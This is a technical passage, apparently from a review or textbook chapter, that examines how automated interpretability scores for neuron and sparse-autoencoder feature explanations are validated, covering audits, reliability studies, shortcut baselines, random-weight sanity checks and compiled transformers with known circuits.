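Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced simulation in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), GPT-2 XL processed 50,000 texts, and GPT-4 received the 20 that most activated each neuron.

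Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of texts may contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts. Even on this mixture, the average score in one layer was only 0.147. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI described most of those neurons as "not very interesting".

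Contractors in this study wrote explanations that were better than GPT-4's. Contractors also judged explanations, because Bills and colleagues worried that GPT-4 might write descriptions that helped another copy of GPT-4 predict a neuron's activity but made little sense to a person. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the raters preferred the explanations with higher scores.

This result makes it less likely that the two models share a private code. It is weaker evidence that people understand the descriptions, because people can prefer a description without being able to predict anything from it. The result also covers only GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons in 2023, and later studies have used different explainers, scorers, features and scores.

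### High scores for wrong descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of these explanations, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 with the highest scores (at least 0.8). They treated each one as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else.

Checking such a claim requires both text that fits the description and text that activates the neuron. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each in a sentence. A manual check found over 95% of the generated sentences valid. *Precision* is the share of these sentences that activated the neuron. They also searched a large collection of texts for phrases that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them. *Recall* is the share of these phrases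 that it covered.

The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday, inactive in one about Thursday, and active in one about Philadelphia. The descriptions still carried some information, since the real pairs scored 0.56 on a combined measure of precision and recall, while descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero. But within this high-scoring group, higher simulation scores were not associated with better audit results (correlation −0.1).

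Huang and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a neuron that is active only on "2000" and an explainer that describes it as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong. The simulation score used ten texts: five that activated the neuron most and five drawn at random. The first five all contain "2000", so the description predicts them well. Only a text with "2001" can expose the mistake. If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance of finding at least one among the five random texts is

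1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The wrong description would therefore get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. Adding random texts helps very little, because nearly all of them are about something else. Testing on sentences written to fit the description reveals the error immediately.

Summarize and Score, which Atkinson and Feucht also describe, measures how many standard deviations more active a feature is on texts generated to fit the description than on unrelated ones. This would lower the score of "year 2000 and 2001", since the neuron would be inactive on half the generated texts. If "2000" raises the activity by eight standard deviations, the score would fall from 8 to 4, which still looks high to anyone who doesn't know that 8 was possible. The method also cannot discover that a neuron responds to Philadelphia, because a sentence generated to illustrate "days of the week" would not be about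 Philadelphia.

Some descriptions are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of those in the OpenAI dataset contain the words "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether pasta or flour counts. Another describes "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not cover question marks. The score therefore depends partly on how the scorer interprets the description, and a human reader may interpret it differently. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead. They concede that people would need training to read any restricted language, so this approach loses much of the appeal of plain English.

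### What the feature causes

All of these tests concern the texts that activate a feature. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might help to count sentences. The explanation "full stops" predicts its activity equally well in both cases.

Bills and colleagues had a second score that does involve the model's output. They replaced a neuron's real activity with the scorer's predictions, ran the rest of the model and measured how far the probabilities of the next word moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). They then compared this with the movement when they replaced the activity with its average:

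ablation score = 1 − (average JSD with predicted activity / average JSD with mean activity)

If replacing the neuron's activity with the predicted activity changes the output by 0.02, and replacing it with the average activity changes the output by 0.05, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6. Errors lower the score more where the neuron has more effect on the output. Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation score, which takes less compute and which they found to be a reasonable substitute. The ablation score also cannot distinguish the two full-stop neurons, because if the scorer predicts the activity exactly, the output doesn't change and the score is 1, whatever the neuron does.

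Huang and colleagues tested effects with the interchange interventions used in causal abstraction. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron stores the year, giving it the activity it had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran similar tests on groups of neurons with descriptions about numbers, verbs, times or places, using tasks such as converting units and naming capitals. For each task they selected neurons in three ways:

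- at random
- by the score of a GPT-4 explanation that mentioned the concept
- by how closely the neuron's activity followed the relevant words

Neurons chosen by their explanations changed the output about as often as random ones, except on numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen directly by their activity did much better on every task. Huang and colleagues found no single neuron that could change the model's answer in the expected way.

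The test is harsh on the explanations because they describe only when a neuron is active, not what happens when it is changed. A concept may also be spread over hundreds of neurons, so changing a few could have no visible effect even if their descriptions are right. But this does not explain why neurons selected by activity did so much better on the same tasks. The difference is probably due to the descriptions' poor precision and recall, since the activity of many neurons labelled "numbers" did not closely track numbers.

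Bills and colleagues also optimized directions in one layer to make their activity easier for GPT-4 to predict, which raised the average score from the layer's 0.147 to 0.718. The search did not require GPT-2 XL to use the resulting directions. A high score shows that a direction's activity can be described, but the model may not use that direction.

More recent work often relies on *steering*, in which a researcher amplifies a feature and observes how the model's output changes. Van der Ben and colleagues see such tests as complementary to automated scores, which can cover millions of features, while causal methods currently cannot. But steering can grade an explanation only if it predicts how the output will change, which a description of the texts that activate a feature does not do.

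### How much the scores depend on the pipeline

The reliability study by van der Ben and colleagues (July 2026), mentioned earlier for its near-zero result on Pythia-160M, also covered the multilingual model Apertus-8B. It examined simulation, detection, fuzzing and *purity* scores. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the score is high if the texts that express it are also the ones with the strongest activity. For detection and fuzzing, the study used a ranking-based measure instead of balanced accuracy, with 0.5 again meaning chance.

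The researchers changed one part of the pipeline at a time. They took the texts from four collections, or drew them at random five times from a feature's 100 most activating passages. They used either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini as the explainer. They also had a language model reword each description three times without changing its meaning. The table gives the reliability estimates for Pythia first and Apertus second. An estimate of 1 is perfect, and one below 0.5 is poor.

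| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Except in fuzzing, rewording a description had little effect, while drawing new texts removed most of the agreement. Differences between the descriptions can't be the main cause of this loss. For one feature, five draws produced nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

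On Pythia, the mean simulation score across about 240 features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Chance effects of individual texts should mostly cancel out over that many features, so a difference this large suggests that something affected a whole draw at once. A shift common to all features would lower the reliability estimate even if every feature kept its rank, but the ranks changed too. The ten features with the highest simulation, detection or purity scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random sets of ten would, which is less than one feature on average.

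The conclusion about fuzzing may apply only to this version of the test. Fuzzing scores on Pythia averaged between 0.53 and 0.57 in every condition, barely above chance, so there was little signal for repeated measurements to reproduce. Simulation also appears to have differed from the original method, because the published prompt asks for one number per text instead of one per token.

Van der Ben and colleagues then compared these effects with that of the sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) design, which researchers usually want to measure. They divided the variance in scores among the four pipeline choices and three SAE designs. Design accounted for at most 3% of the variance, except in detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15%. The collection of texts and the random draw accounted for most of the rest in simulation, detection and purity. Wording was the largest source of variance for fuzzing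 on Apertus, at 57%.

Design may account for only a small share of the variation in scores because the three designs produce equally understandable features, not necessarily because the scores failed to detect a real difference. But if a paper tests each design on only one draw of texts, its results can't show whether an autoencoder scored higher because it was better or because the draw was lucky. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation on several draws. They would treat the scores with caution if the reliability estimate is below 0.5, or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance.

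They also stress that they studied reliability, not validity. They used one scorer and one layer of each model, and the model that reworded the descriptions also scored them, which may have made the scores look less sensitive to wording than they are. More fundamentally, repeating a test cannot expose a fault that occurs every time.

### Scoring well without an explanation

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a fault in how some pipelines build their test items. Much of the evidence comes from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features, explanations and past fuzzing results. A typical fuzzing run there has 20 active texts and 5 inactive ones, and the software marks words in both.

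In an active text, the software marks every word whose activity is at least 30% of that text's peak. An inactive text has no activity, so the software marks *n* arbitrary words, where *n* is the average number of active words per active text, rounded up. That average includes weakly active words below the 30% threshold, so inactive texts usually have more marks than active ones.

Six invented texts show the effect. The first four are active, with 3, 2, 4 and 3 active words, so *n* is 3. The *count rule* uses neither the words nor the explanation, and rejects a text only if it has exactly *n* marks.

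| Text | Activity of its active words | Marks | Count rule | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2, 1 | 1 | accept | yes |
| B | 8, 1 | 1 | accept | yes |
| C | 9, 6, 2, 1 | 2 | accept | yes |
| D | 10, 9, 8 | 3 | reject | no |
| E | none | 3 | reject | yes |
| F | none | 3 | reject | yes |

The rule accepts three of the four active texts and rejects both inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.75 + 1) = 0.875. It would get the same score whether the explanation was "days of the week", "pizza" or blank.

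The count rule reached 0.969 on 1,001 stored runs covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The language models that scored the same runs, mainly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. The reconstruction seems sound because running the site's scoring code on all 2,030 stored runs in the study gave the same marks and reproduced the order in which the site stored the texts.

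The comparison is somewhat unfair because the count rule uses *n*, which the language models were not given. Chen therefore tried a rule that accepts a text if it has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the run. It did well on the first 500 features, so Chen tested it unchanged on 500 new ones, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. This rule still has an advantage, because it uses all 25 texts in a run, while the language models were given five at a time. A rule that uses only one text, and accepts it if its marks form an unbroken stretch, scored slightly higher, at 0.913.

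The result on a second model, Gemma-2-2B, is less clear. Only 27 stored runs were available, for 12 features. The count rule again did much better than the language models when it had *n*, scoring 0.981 against 0.794. Without *n*, the rule based on the largest count scored 0.837. The 95% interval for its advantage ran from −0.134 to 0.171, so it is unclear whether this rule beats the language models.

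Simulation scoring has the same problem as fuzzing. Neuronpedia cuts most of its GPT-2 examples to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91% of the active examples. Predicting activity only on the ninth token gives an average simulation score of 0.732. Chen trained a small model on these passages without explanations, and it reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with explanations.

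Because the OpenAI data mixes strongly activating and random texts, a predictor can also score well just by knowing which texts are active. On 400 neurons, a predictor that knew only the average activity of each text would score 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen does not consider this a flaw in itself, since a good description should help to identify the active texts. But a single correlation can hide how well an explanation predicts activity *within* a text, so Chen recommends reporting that part separately.

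### Did the scorers use the shortcuts?

A rule can reach 0.969 by counting marks, but the language models may have reached 0.838 in a different way. Chen checked this by comparing texts from the same run. If the scorers had followed the count, they would have rejected more of the active texts with exactly *n* marks, like text D, but neither model did.

There was some evidence that Gemini used a different shortcut, checking whether the middle word was marked. It accepted active texts 24 percentage points less often when that word was unmarked. For Llama, the difference was under 4 points and compatible with zero. Texts with an unmarked middle word may also be harder to judge, but then Llama would probably have more trouble with them too.

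Chen also removed the shortcuts by giving each inactive text the pattern of marks from an active one. The count rule's score dropped to 0.499, or chance. A local copy of Llama scored 0.861 with the original marks, and its score changed by only 0.001 with the new ones. Chen concludes that readers can learn little about an explanation from the level of its score on data like Neuronpedia's. That seems too pessimistic for Llama's fuzzing scores, because this experiment suggests that the marks contributed almost nothing to them. The conclusion does hold for a score reported without such an experiment, because a reader cannot rule out the shortcut.

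The shortcuts may not change which features or autoencoders rank higher, and Chen does not claim that published rankings are wrong. In one test, Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, scored 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages and again on passages without the position cue. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. By the criterion Chen had set in advance, this did not show that the cue had distorted the ranking.

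The test might have missed a distortion, though. When Chen added a position cue to half of the features, the criterion detected no harm in any of 200 trials. The cue raised the scores but hardly changed their order, so it remains unknown whether the test would detect a real reordering.

Chen also examined two autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B, one with 131,000 features and one with 16,000. In an earlier study, the larger one had a fuzzing score 0.03 higher. Removing the mark cues changed the gap by only 0.004. However, Llama's scores were already slightly higher for the smaller autoencoder before the cues were removed, and the interval for the difference included zero, so the experiment neither confirms nor overturns the published order.

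### Comparing every score with a rule and a shuffled explanation

Chen's remedy is to report two other numbers beside every score. One is the result of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and the other is the scorer's own result when it receives a description belonging to a different feature. A score counts as evidence about the explanation only if

score with the real explanation > best explanation-free rule ≥ score with a shuffled explanation

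The stored fuzzing scores fail the first part because 0.838 is below 0.969. To show that a scorer can pass, Chen cut new 64-token passages from web text at random positions, so the peak could be anywhere. Predicting activity on the middle token then scored 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

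A researcher may of course fail to think of the best rule. For shortcuts that depend on the marks alone, there is a formula for how well any rule could do:

best balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + D)

D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often each pattern of marks occurs in active and inactive texts. In the invented example, one mark occurs in 50% of active texts, two in 25% and three in 25%, while every inactive text has three. The differences are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75, so D is 0.75 and the limit is 0.875, which the count rule had already reached. If the marks follow the same distribution in both kinds of text, D is zero and no rule based on them can beat chance, so designing the items this way is safer than searching for shortcuts afterwards.

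A shuffled explanation is easy to outscore. For a feature that is active only on Monday and Friday, "days of the week" is wrong about five of the seven days, but it would still score far higher than a shuffled explanation such as "mentions of pizza". The comparison shows that the scorer used the description and that the description contained some relevant information, but not that the feature reflects anything the model learned, since features of randomly initialised models can also get high scores. A better test for the Monday-and-Friday feature would be to write sentences that mention each day and record which ones activate it, as Huang and colleagues did for their 300 neurons.

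## Testing metrics on random models and random features

Researchers can rarely check a metric against a known answer, but they do know that an untrained neural network has learned nothing, because its weights are random. If a metric scores features from an untrained network as highly as features from a trained one, a high score cannot be evidence that the network learned those features. This test doesn't require people to judge explanations.

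Failing the test is a reason to reject a metric as evidence of learning, but passing it does not show that the metric measures the quality of explanations. For example, a metric that measured how far a network's weights had moved since the start of training would separate trained networks from untrained ones perfectly, even though it ignores explanations.

### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

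In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this reasoning to explanation methods. Every method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that don't affect the method's output. Adebayo and colleagues argued that users should reject a method whose invariances conflict with their task. For example, someone looking for a fault in a model needs saliency maps that depend on the model's weights.

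"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compares the saliency map at each stage with the original. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. That network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

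The plain gradient measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the model's output. Maps based on it changed substantially in both tests, and so did GradCAM's. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network. Its maps stayed the same however many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. A viewer could easily mistake such a map for a good explanation, because people expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

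For integrated gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. After they randomized the top layers, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero if the calculation included the sign of each pixel's importance, but stayed high if it ignored signs. The check therefore relies on its own metric for the similarity between maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these checks also depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that outline it, since there is little else to outline. In the paper's experiments, each image contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. The trained networks' maps then highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation and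 the plain gradient both passed this version of the test, so according to the paper, the checks give no reason to prefer either.

This reply undermines the general claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. But in the original experiment, the maps for ordinary photographs stayed the same after the weights were randomized, so those maps could not have helped anyone find a fault in the weights.

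### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to automated interpretability scores. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model at the very start of training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
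- the same, but with the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token
- a control, in which the trained model received new random numbers in place of the embedding every time a token appeared

In the control, the same word never looks the same twice to the model, so the autoencoder should find nothing that anyone can describe.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 random features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The random models' scores were much closer to the trained models' scores than to the control's. Heap and colleagues also list results for individual, randomly chosen features of the largest model. The table summarises those from layers 0, 4, 8 and 12, two per layer. A score of 0.5 is chance.

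| Version | Lowest | Highest | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Random weights, original embeddings | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Control | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

Eight features are too few to measure the gap between the trained and random versions, but they show that random weights can produce features with high scores.

One likely reason is that the text itself has structure. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for that word. Heap and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument. Suppose the network's input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a list of coefficients that are mostly zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

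*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed from *D* to *WD*, but the coefficients *z* are the same, so an autoencoder may still recover them. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. In small experiments, random networks seemed to make even unstructured inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues do not determine how much of their result comes from the text and how much from the networks.

A defender of the scores can reply that they are correct. In layer 16 of the model with random weights, one feature had a fuzzing score of 0.97 and was active almost only on "record", so "the word 'record'" is a true description of it. The score measures how well a description predicts activity, not whether the model learned the feature. This is a good defence of the score as a measure of descriptions, but not of its use as evidence that an autoencoder has found learned structure. Heap and colleagues similarly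 claim only that high average scores are insufficient proof that autoencoders find learned structure in trained models. They do not claim that autoencoders find none there.

They also tried to separate the versions by the entropy of a feature's activity across tokens, which is zero if the feature is active on a single token and higher if its activity is spread over many. The "record" feature had an entropy of 0.001. A feature from the same layer of the trained model, described as covering death, mourning and memorials, had a higher entropy, 0.54, but a lower fuzzing score, 0.87. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones.

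The control's features also had high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. But they scored poorly, and in the random models scores tended to fall as entropy rose. The trained model had features with both high entropy and high scores, so that combination is better evidence of learning than the average score.

### Autoencoders that miss the true features

Researchers can also keep the language model and test the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four autoencoder designs with the correct settings, 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time. The usual measure of success is

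explained variance = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error / variance of the data)

When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs had an explained variance of about 71%. But TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, but its explained variance was about 67%.

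Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many features can be active for each data point. The other designs apply softer limits, which leave more room to fit the data with the wrong features.

The low recovery on the more realistic data is less surprising given that some features occurred far more often than others. Their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity. The autoencoders found mostly common features, and could reconstruct much of the data while missing nearly all the rare ones. Uneven frequencies cannot explain the result for equally common features, so that result is the clearer evidence that good reconstruction does not imply correct features.

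### Autoencoders with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that could learn less. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. There were three baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
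- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, and only the directions and the activation thresholds learn.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** both parts learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which is an angle of about 37 degrees.

The researchers used three tests besides reconstruction. To test interpretability, they had GPT-4o mini describe features and score the descriptions with a detection test. The probing test measured how well the single best feature predicted a concept, such as the topic of a text. To test editing, they copied feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language spoken there.

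The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. The scores were 0.69 compared with 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing. However, the best baseline was not the same for all three metrics, as the table shows for the BatchTopK design on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
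|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every metric. Across two designs and three layers of two language models, the trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training does improve scores, but often by so little that a good score alone is almost no evidence of how much an autoencoder learned.

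The editing scores also need a baseline. Each score averages how often the intended fact changed and how often the other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for a score of 0.5. On the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, every autoencoder scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. These scores are probably similar because none of the edits worked well. The Frozen Decoder's 0.55 in the table is also much closer to the 0.5 baseline than to the trained autoencoder's 0.72.

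Another objection is that the baselines are only partly random. The Frozen Decoder has a trained encoder, and the interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. A high score on these tests therefore does not show that random features are interpretable.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder can learn more than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within the permitted angle of any of the 73,728 random starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction can contain information about a true feature without reaching it. A permitted direction can have the form

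0.8 × random start + 0.6 × any perpendicular direction

and in a space of 2,304 dimensions, a true feature is almost perpendicular to a random start. The learned direction can therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the true feature, compared with about 0.02 for two unrelated directions. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the limit on this alignment fell to about 0.31. Editing dropped from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64, so the scores did not depend much on the extra freedom.

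The Frozen Encoder is the hardest baseline to dismiss, because random weights largely determine what activates each feature, yet about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. The encoder's inputs are activations from a trained language model, so the feature descriptions may reflect something the language model learned, even though the encoder learned only thresholds.

Korznikov and colleagues also respond to the argument that autoencoders learn concepts as groups of features. They say that researchers label and edit features one at a time, and that the best baseline was still only 3% to 8% behind the autoencoders when probes used five features instead of one. They present their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than a rejection of autoencoders, and recommend that papers on new autoencoder designs report all three baselines beside every score.

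### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

A metric should also score a description lower after someone has damaged it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet". The table gives recall and precision, as in the audit by Huang and colleagues, and also intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do either.

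| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a feature that responds to pets, recall cannot distinguish the correct description "pet" from the broader "animal", and precision cannot distinguish it from the narrower "dog" or "cat". A common type of human study has the same fault as recall, because participants see only the most activating pictures and judge whether the description fits them.

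Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests and applied them to 18 metrics. In the *missing labels* test, they took a correct list of the inputs that contain a concept and removed half of it at random. In the *extra labels* test, they added random inputs until the list was twice as long. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated ones. Only five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

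Most of the failures involve features that are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 texts, and a description covers those 10 and 10 others. Its balanced accuracy is

½ × (10/10 + 9,980/9,990) = 0.9995

When a feature is rarely active, a description of it can have almost perfect balanced accuracy even though half the inputs it covers don't activate the feature and its IoU is 0.5. This failure affects many published scores, because autoencoder features are rarely active by design and detection tests usually report balanced accuracy.

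A good formula can also fail because of the texts chosen for the test. Correlation passed when the inputs were a random sample. When half the inputs were those that activated the neuron most strongly, as in the first simulation scores, it detected the extra labels for only 60% of real neurons. This supports Huang and colleagues' explanation of how wrong descriptions got high simulation scores. Tests that use only texts written to fit a description, such as Summarize and Score, have the opposite bias.

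As a further check, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known concepts, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, and measured how consistently each metric scored right descriptions above wrong ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, while recall got 0.67. Balanced accuracy got 0.80, nearly the same as F1 and IoU at 0.81, even though it had failed the extra labels test. A metric that fails that test can fail to penalize descriptions that are too broad, but may still be good at rejecting unrelated ones.

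Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the two tests as necessary but not sufficient. A metric could pass if its score fell by just over 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that variation between samples of text could easily hide. Correlation passed both tests, yet on Neuronpedia's passages a rule that ignored the explanation could achieve a high correlation.

### Small and large disturbances

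Hedström and colleagues built a similar test, MetaQuantus, for metrics that grade saliency maps. They add noise to an image's pixels or to the network's weights, then recalculate the explanation and its score. Small disturbances leave the predicted class unchanged, and large ones change it. After a small disturbance, a metric should give similar scores and rank explanation methods in the same order. After a large one, its scores should be different and lower. MetaQuantus averages four numbers between 0 and 1:

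¼ × (p_small + (1 − p_large) + share of ranks kept + share of scores lowered)

*p* is the average p-value from a statistical test comparing scores before and after the disturbance. A high value means the test found little difference. The table shows four metrics on ImageNet photographs, averaged over disturbances to pixels and to weights. Pixel-Flipping is a deletion score. Faithfulness Correlation compares pixels' importance with the change in output when they are replaced, and Complexity measures how spread out a map is.

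| Metric | Similar after small | Different after large | Ranks kept after small | Lower after large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Pointing game | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Complexity | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

P-values average about 0.5 when scores differ only by chance, so the values near 0.5 in the first column are not a defect. The 0.34 for Faithfulness Correlation is more serious, because two random rankings of the experiment's three explanation methods would agree on a given place one time in three. Noise too weak to change the classifier's answer therefore scrambled this metric's ranking.

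The pointing game has the opposite problem, since large disturbances lowered only 11% of its scores. Hedström and colleagues suggest that the marked object often fills so much of the picture that even a scattered map can peak inside it. The metric was more sensitive on a dataset with smaller objects.

The large disturbances may not be a fair test of faithfulness metrics. A gradient map of a scrambled network may describe that network as accurately as the original map described the original network. A good faithfulness metric would then give both maps the same score, and MetaQuantus would rate the metric lower as a result. A fairer test would scramble the network but keep the original map, as in the earlier loan network example.

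## Testing metrics on models whose workings are known

Testing a metric on a random network can show that the metric gives high scores too easily, but not whether it scores the right explanation highest, because a random network has no right explanation. Researchers have to build one into the network. Planting a rule in the training data does not guarantee that the network learns it, so they also need some control over the network's internal workings.

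### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two kinds of instruction. Elementwise instructions change the value at each position in a text separately, as a transformer's MLP layers do. Select-aggregate instructions choose some positions and average their values, as attention heads do. Tracr replaces each instruction with a ready-made block of weights, puts the blocks in a workable order and gives every variable its own dimensions in the network's activations. The network needs no training, and the program fully describes what each part does.

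One of the compiled networks that Miller and colleagues used reports the share of x's so far. Its program has two steps:

is_x = 1 if the letter is x, otherwise 0

share = average of is_x over all letters so far

For "xacx", the first step gives 1, 0, 0, 1 and the second gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP computes is_x and an attention head in the next layer takes the average.

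Compiled networks look very different from trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compresses the variables into fewer dimensions. After compression, a sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8. The compressed network seemed to store each number's target position differently, so the original program no longer described it exactly.

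### Networks trained to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, start from an ordinary transformer and train it to behave like a compiled one under interchange interventions, the activation swaps used in causal abstraction. The training minimises a sum of three errors:

total error = output error + circuit error + *w* × strictness error

The output error is the usual error on the task. The circuit error is high if swapping the activations of a component in the circuit has a different effect from the same swap in the compiled network. The strictness error is high if swapping the activations of a component outside the circuit changes the output. When Gupta and colleagues left out the strictness error, the networks passed the circuit test, but components outside the circuit also affected their outputs.

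The collection has 86 networks, nearly all based on compiled programs. Gupta and colleagues trained the main 16 until they passed every swap test on held-out inputs. Even so, replacing activations with zeros (zero ablation) revealed effects from components outside the circuits, while replacing them with averages did not. The strictness error allows this because a component can add the same constant to every answer without any swap revealing it. Gupta and colleagues concede that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

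### From a planted program to a score

Suppose a researcher uses a search method to find the circuit in the network that counts x's. The method gives every connection an importance score, and the researcher compares these scores with the planted circuit. The table below uses invented scores and omits most of the connections.

| Connection | In the planted circuit? | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 1 → averaging head | yes | 0.9 |
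| Averaging head → output | yes | 0.8 |
| Letters → MLP 1 | yes | 0.3 |
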